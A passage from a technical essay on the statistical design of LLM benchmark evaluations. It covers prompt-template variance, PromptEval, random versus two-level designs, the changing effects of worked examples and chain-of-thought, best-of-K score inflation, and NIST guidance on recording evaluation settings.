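Rankings became more stable too. If the true gap between models A and B is δ, their scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, and the correlation between the scores is ρ, the chance that a run reverses their order is

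Φ( −|δ| / √(σ²_A + σ²_B − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The team summarised this curve by its area over a range of possible gaps. When they randomised all four variables, the area fell by 12% on MMLU-Pro, 24% on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard, and 32% on Winogrande.

These results are in the direction the derivation predicts, but I would not rely on their sizes. An average correlation of 0.457 between 100 items would give single runs a standard deviation of about 31 points, compared with the 2 to 4 points reported for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The area for HellaSwag after randomisation implies that the gap between two models still had a standard deviation of about 13 points, but independent draws on 100 items could produce at most 10. In some tests, the team deliberately kept one variable as a source of variation between runs, which may explain part of the mismatch.

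### Estimating the spread over many prompts

An average over prompts doesn't reveal how badly a model does with a poor one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the whole distribution of scores over a given pool of templates. The 5th percentile, for example, might describe a user who knows little about prompting, and the 95th an expert. The method has three steps:

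1. Choose a small set of template–item pairs to run. Each new pair uses one of the templates with the fewest answers so far and, among the items not yet paired with it, one with the fewest. Simple random draws are less stable because they leave some templates with hardly any answers.
2. Fit a logistic model in which the probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))). Here θ_i measures how well template i works and β_j how hard item j is.
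3. Use the model to predict the result for every pair that was not run, then average the real and predicted results for each template.

With 200 answers and 100 templates, each template gets two answers, so its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The statistical model corrects for the difficulty of the two items. More elaborate versions also use the text or format of the templates, so that each template's estimate draws on results from similar templates.

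Maia Polo and colleagues checked the method against full results for 15 open-weight models on MMLU, with 100 templates. In a typical subject, 200 answers, less than 1% of all template-question pairs, were enough to estimate the median accurately. Extreme percentiles needed more answers. Overall, the team says good estimates take the equivalent of two to four ordinary single-template evaluations.

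The logistic model assumes that a template has the same advantage, in log-odds, on every item, and the proof that the estimates converge depends on the model being right. A template that helps with calculations but hurts on factual questions would violate this assumption. The resulting error is probably smaller for a template's average than for individual items, but it is still a reason to test a few templates on every item.

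In the full MMLU results, template effects also partly cancelled out across subjects. Most models' scores varied by about 10 points across templates within a subject, but much less when averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Rankings were less stable when the judge's prompt varied. When the team gave GPT-4o-mini 100 different judging prompts on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the ranking of four similar models changed with 36% of the prompts.

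The software package *N²* (2025) extends this approach by using results from similar models and tasks to fill in missing ones, whereas PromptEval treats each model and task separately. *N²* could recover the distributions with 30% of the entries missing, but it needs results from other models.

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) estimate how many random prompts an evaluator needs. They suggest using enough to get an average (and a variance) within 0.01 of the true value at least 90% of the time. To find that number, they run a reference model on 100 random prompts, then find the smallest subset size that nearly always comes close enough to the result for all 100.

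The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the model. On GPQA Diamond, the standard deviation across prompts was 7.1 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.7 for the steadiest of the five models tested. Getting the average within a point therefore takes about 138 prompts for DeepSeek-V3 and 8 for the steadiest model, by the formula used earlier for repeated runs, (1.645 s)². Lior and colleagues' procedure can't return 138 because it treats the 100 prompts as the whole population. It would return about 58 for a model as variable as DeepSeek-V3, which is too few, and even fewer if the reference model were steady.

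### Random draws against two-level designs

Li, Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between random draws and factorial designs. They checked both against the true averages from the maths task with 3,072 configurations described in the first section. The models were GPT-4o-mini, a DeepSeek chat model and Qwen 2.5.

To test random sampling, they drew some configurations at random, ran each on all 20 questions, and calculated an average and a 95% confidence interval. They repeated this 50 times and counted how often the interval contained the true average. That share passed 95% within 30 configurations, or 600 answers instead of 61,440.

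The two-level design used one "low" and one "high" level of each variable in every combination, for a total of 2⁶ = 64 configurations. After enough repetition, its intervals contained the true average only 30% to 50% of the time. In a version that repeated each configuration three times, they contained it at most 40% of the time.

This share, which the paper calls "accuracy", measures coverage, so an interval can count as accurate just by being wide. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across configurations. Thirty random draws give an interval of about ±3.7 points and 300 draws give about ±1.1, but both cover the true average 95% of the time. This is why more draws did not improve "accuracy". A two-level design could even produce estimates that are closer to the truth on average and still have poor coverage, if its intervals were too narrow.

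They probably were too narrow, because the choice of levels adds an error that repeating the same 64 configurations can't reveal. Take an invented variable with four levels, which score 60%, 62%, 70% and 80%, an average of 68%. A design with one level from the lower half and one from the upper half gives one of these results:

| Levels chosen | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 65% | −3 |
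| 60% and 80% | 70% | +2 |
| 62% and 70% | 66% | −2 |
| 62% and 80% | 71% | +3 |

The errors cancel over many designs, but each design's estimate is off by 2 or 3 points, so an interval of ±1.5 points would never contain the true average. The comparison at 30 runs is also unfair to the factorial design, because stopping before all 64 configurations have been run leaves it unbalanced.

Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that factorial designs exist to measure the influence of variables. A half-fraction can give a good estimate of the effect of switching from one prompt to another even if it gives no information about the average over all prompts. The poor coverage is a good reason not to report the average of a two-level screen as a model's general score, but screens can still be used to find variables that matter. Two-level designs also don't always have poor coverage. In the same paper,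 one reached over 95% coverage with fewer than 20 runs on a simulation of chaotic systems.

### What randomising costs

An average over configurations depends on how often each one is drawn. In three of their simulation tasks, Li, Wang and colleagues drew configurations with unequal frequencies that were meant to be realistic, but counted the equally weighted average as the truth. Coverage was often poor and could fall as the sample grew, to about 20% on a rainfall task, because the intervals narrowed around the average for common configurations. For a benchmark, it is at least as reasonable to count the average weighted by realistic frequencies as the truth. Few people ask a maths question in German, add seven worked examples and tell the model that it is a student, but equal weighting gives that configuration as much influence as a plain question in English.

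A small pool of templates limits how precise the average can be, as a small set of judges does. With ten templates and a standard deviation of 4 points between templates, the remaining error is 1.3 points. A faulty setting also distorts the average. If one of the ten templates cuts off every answer, a model that should score 70% scores 63%, and the overall average does not show the cause.

Some variables can't practically change from item to item. An evaluator normally runs a whole benchmark in one software package and on one kind of hardware, so the effects of those choices average out only over many complete runs. An evaluator who uses two packages has sampled that variable only twice, even if the benchmark has 10,000 items.

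The average also doesn't show which variables matter, but an evaluator who records the configuration of every item can learn some of this afterwards with a regression. *Metastudies for robust tests of theory* recommends a similar use of randomised data to test robustness. With 3,200 independent answers at 70% accuracy, and each two-level variable set by a coin toss, the standard error of a main effect is about 1.6 points, the same as in the 16-run half-fraction. The half-fraction is more precise if every run uses the same items. Random draws don't permanently confound any two effects, but variables with many levels leave few answers at each level, and a rare combination may never come up.

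### A mixed strategy

An evaluator doesn't have to treat every variable the same way. A practical plan would randomise the ones that are easy to change and test the others separately:

| Variables | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Template wording, worked examples, option order and labels | Draw new levels for each item, and use the same draws for every model |
| Scoring rule and judge | Apply every level to the saved answers |
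| Software package, API provider | Run the whole benchmark at two or more levels |
| Dataset version, time limit and other conditions that define the test | Fix and record |

For the first row, balanced draws like PromptEval's are better than independent ones because they give every template about the same number of items. The evaluator should read some complete prompts and replies for each level before starting, to catch faulty ones, and publish the list of draws so that others can repeat the test.

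This plan also eases a trade-off in Messing's budget calculations, where an evaluator following the guided plan tried other prompts only after using every question. If each question comes with a new prompt, every call adds variety in both.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 open-ended items, and the evaluator uses two software packages and three judges. Each model gives 1,000 answers, which the judges score in 3,000 calls. If template effects have a standard deviation of 4 points and the pool of templates is large, they contribute only 4/√1,000 = 0.13 points to the standard error of the overall average, compared with 4 points for a single shared template. With so few packages and judges, the evaluator should report the score for each of the six combinations next to the average. If a regression on the recorded configurations shows that one template reverses the order of two models, a follow-up run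 can test that template on all 500 items.

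## Whether a variable can stay fixed

An evaluator who uses a mixed strategy still fixes some variables. The evidence for fixing them comes from experiments with particular models, and newer models may respond differently. Even if a variable's effect stays the same, fixing it at one level can mislead, because developers can search for a favourable level or tune a model to a published one, and because one level may suit some models better than others.

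### Worked examples on older and newer models

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two sets of maths problems, with and without worked examples, and told every model to reason step by step. The examples clearly helped two models from 2023, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. They mostly made no difference to the larger Qwen2.5 models or lowered their accuracy. They also helped LLaMA3.2-1B, a newer but very small model, so a model's ability seems to matter more than its age.

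Some of the apparent benefit of worked examples came from scoring. Common harnesses took the last number in a reply as the answer, and often misread replies that put the answer in a box. Worked examples led models to write answers in a form the harnesses could extract. After the team corrected the answer-extraction code, most models did best without examples, so a benefit measured with the old code would have disappeared.

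Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, gave the same prompts to an older and a newer model from each of three developers. The results cover 195 Python tasks, with three attempts per prompt. These are the changes in the share of attempts that passed the tests, in percentage points, calculated from the published counts:

| Older → newer model | Effect of two worked examples | Effect of a step-by-step instruction |
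|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | +4.3 → +1.2 | −0.5 → −0.9 |
| Qwen2 7B → Qwen2.5 7B | −2.1 → +0.9 | −1.2 → −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B → Mistral-Large | +3.8 → +4.8 | +3.4 → −1.5 |

The benefit of worked examples shrank for GPT, grew slightly for Mistral and changed sign for Qwen. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that prompting techniques age differently in each model family. This may be true, but 195 tasks are too few to establish it. If 10% of tasks change result between two prompts, the standard error is about 2.3 points for each effect and about 3.2 points for each change in effect between models. The largest change in the table is about 5 points, which is less than two standard errors. The two Mistral models also differ in size (7 and 123 billion parameters), which may explain some of the change between them.

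The evidence conflicts on whether worked examples help models trained to reason at length. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about distorted versions of everyday situations, they lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. OpenAI advises plain prompts for its reasoning models, according to *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025). But *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) found that carefully chosen examples raised such models' accuracy in physics, and *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) also reports gains. An evaluator therefore can't assume in advance whether examples will raise or lower a new reasoning model's accuracy.

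Prompt effects also do not steadily disappear as models improve. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to prompts. But mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, tended to be more sensitive than ordinary models from the same family.

### When the same instruction no longer does the same thing

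Evaluators measure the effect of step-by-step reasoning by comparing answers given after reasoning with answers given directly. Many newer models reason in writing even when the prompt asks for only the answer, so the two settings of this variable have become more alike.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) distinguished two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for only the final answer. For a forced answer, the evaluator wrote the opening of the reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode off on 398 problems from MATH-500. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced answers.

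The difference comes mostly from replies that ran past 16 tokens, which made up 79% of the requested answers. If long replies score like step-by-step answers and short ones like forced answers, the gain over requested answers should be

(1 − w) × (C − F) = 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points

where w is the share of long replies, C is step-by-step accuracy and F is forced accuracy. That is close to the measured 2.7. A small effect on a new model may therefore mean that the model already reasons without being told to, and not that reasoning has stopped helping. In 16 of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its direct answers. Their list of such claims includes the study by Rudyk and colleagues, which asked for a Python function in one code block.

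Across 29 open-weight models, changing whether the prompt requested a direct answer or the evaluator forced one reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. It also reversed the effect of adding five example questions with answers but no working. These examples lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points when the answer was requested and raised it by 2.9 points when it was forced. With requested answers, the examples cut the share of long replies from 44% to 4%, so they suppressed useful reasoning.

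Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. Evaluators who have run benchmarks with reasoning off for years can't do so with these models unless the interface allows forced answers, so they need to test the choice of a new setting separately.

### A small repeat screen

An evaluator who wants to reuse fixed levels on a new model should first read about 50 replies to check whether the answer extractor finds the answers, whether any reply hits the length limit, and how often the model reasons when asked not to. On maths problems, 50 questions were enough for Ariel and colleagues to estimate each model's share of long replies, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the full run.

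The next step is to repeat the 16-run half-fraction on the new model and on one older model, with the same items. The older model is included because the software or the provider may have changed since the first screen. With 200 independent answers per run, the screen can detect when a variable's effect differs between the models by about 5 points or more. Showing that a variable is still negligible requires another equivalence test with far more items.

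The levels may need updating too. A new model may use far more tokens, so a limit that never mattered before can start to matter. A very high score also hides a variable's effect. If a model scores 98% at the fixed level, no other level can add more than 2 points, but the variable may matter again on a harder benchmark.

The same check is needed when the judge changes. *AgentJudgeBench* found that, on hard requests, the advantage of a structured judging prompt did not carry over to a different judge and a different plan-writing model.

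### Reporting the best of many configurations

Suppose that a developer tests K configurations and publishes only the best score. If the scores vary around the model's true average with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of σ, the expected overstatement is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ, where E[max] = K ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

Each Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ. The last column uses the 1.5-point standard deviation calculated earlier for nine small variables together:

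| Configurations tried | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Overstatement if σ = 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 points |

A developer who tries ten configurations can thus expect a 2.3-point lead over an equally good rival tested once, even if each variable has an effect well inside a 2-point margin. Negligibility margins are valid only if nobody chose the levels to help a particular model. At a rank-flip rate of 48%, the highest in *SafetyRepro*, three random configurations would include at least one that favours the usual loser about 86% of the time.

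Messing simulated this kind of search on Chatbot Arena matches. The simulation used K = 27 because Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on the site before launch and published only the top scorer's result. The gains are in Elo points, the site's rating scale:

| How the winner of each match is decided | Expected gain from picking the best of 27 | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
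|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| One judge, five prompts | 46 | not given |
| Three judges, one prompt | 46 | not given |
| Three judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

Averaging over three judges and five prompts cuts the gain by 43%, from 56 to 32. Using several judges and prompts matters more on a large leaderboard, where extra matches average out luck in the sample but leave most of the gain if there is only one judge and one prompt (last column).

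An earlier version of the simulation used a 5-point rating scale. Picking the best of 10 configurations added 0.26 points to the score. Averaging over five prompts and three judges cut that increase by 46%, but adding prompts alone barely helped. In the current version, adding prompts helps as much as adding judges. Averaging over both looks dependably useful, but how much either helps alone depends on the data.

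The formula also assumes that all the variants are equally good. If some are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real, and its score is overstated by less than the formula gives.

If an evaluator publishes a fixed configuration before anyone runs the test, no one can choose it afterwards. But developers can then train on the published prompt template, or build several versions of a model and submit the one that the chosen judge scores highest. To limit both problems, the evaluator can publish a pool of prompts and the rule for drawing from it, then make the draw after developers have submitted their final models.

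### One prompt for every model

Giving every model the same prompt treats them alike but may not let each show what it can do. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models of similar size on GSM8K. Mathstral specialises in maths and the other two are general-purpose. Their accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

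| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight worked examples and format instructions | 74.2% | 82.7% | 79.3% |

Mathstral scores 16.5 points higher than Llama when the prompt contains only the question, but 5.1 points lower when it includes worked examples. The step-by-step prompt is the fairest of the three to use for every model, because each model scores highest with it.

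Such a prompt may not exist for a larger group. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. For standard benchmarks, it used worked examples that gave strong results on several models. For harder problems, it omitted the examples so that models could reason for as long as they needed. Omitting the examples suited the base versions of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did substantially worse.

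The alternative is to tune the prompt for each model, as *PhysAI-Bench* did. Giving every model the same number of tries still favors models that are more sensitive to prompts, because they gain more from a search. If scores are normally distributed with the standard deviations that Lior and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, the best of ten prompts would beat the average prompt by 10.9 points for DeepSeek-V3 and by 2.6 points for the model whose scores varied least. An evaluator who has run ten prompts can report both the best score, which is useful to a company that will tune its own prompts, and the average, which is useful to someone who won't.

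A single budget raises the same problem, so the evaluator should also report how often each model ran out.

### Official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices, on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, still cited that draft in its July guide for third-party evaluators, *Best Practice*. The guide takes three design principles from NIST: comparability, external validity (testing under realistic conditions) and cost control.

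To keep results comparable, the network wants the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but it lets prompts and generation settings differ when the goal is to find out what each model can do. This is sensible, although an identical scorer can still be unfair. When Pushkin and colleagues gave one worked example without format instructions, a strict scorer gave Mathstral 60.8%, Llama 10.6% and Qwen 3.0%. When they asked each model to restate its final answer as a number, the order reversed, with Qwen at 86.9%, Llama at 78.0% and Mathstral at 72.2%.

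The network calls the search for a model's best settings "capability elicitation", and the NIST draft calls it performance optimisation. The network's guide tells evaluators to choose settings on one set of items and report results on another, so that settings that did well by chance on the first set don't inflate the score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. For MATH-500, that split leaves only 100 to 150 problems for the final test. At 70% accuracy, a score from 125 problems has a standard error of 4.1 points. However, the guide says the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages, and a larger final set would be better for small benchmarks.

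According to both documents, evaluators should balance thoroughness against their budget. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize. An evaluator who fixes variables to save money therefore can't cite official approval and has to show how much accuracy is lost.

The network asks evaluators to keep full logs with the model version, provider, code version and all relevant settings, and to record which settings they tried and discarded. It also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments before testing the model. These records would let a reader repeat a test and see how many alternatives the evaluators tried first. To judge whether a variable was safe to fix or drop, the reader also needs the evidence behind that decision.

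### What to record about each fixed or dropped variable

- **Level:** the exact value used. For a dropped variable, give whatever is known, such as the provider and the dates of the runs.
- **Reason:** whether the evaluator measured the effect, assumed that it was small, or fixed the variable because it defines the test.
- **Evidence:** the estimated effect with its confidence interval and the negligibility margin, and whether they apply to one model's score, a gap between models or a ranking.
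- **Scope:** the models, benchmark version and levels in that experiment, and the settings of the other variables.
- **Selection:** how many levels the evaluator tried, on which items, and whether the choice came before or after seeing the results.
- **Expiry:** the changes that would call for a new check, such as a new model generation, judge or harness version.
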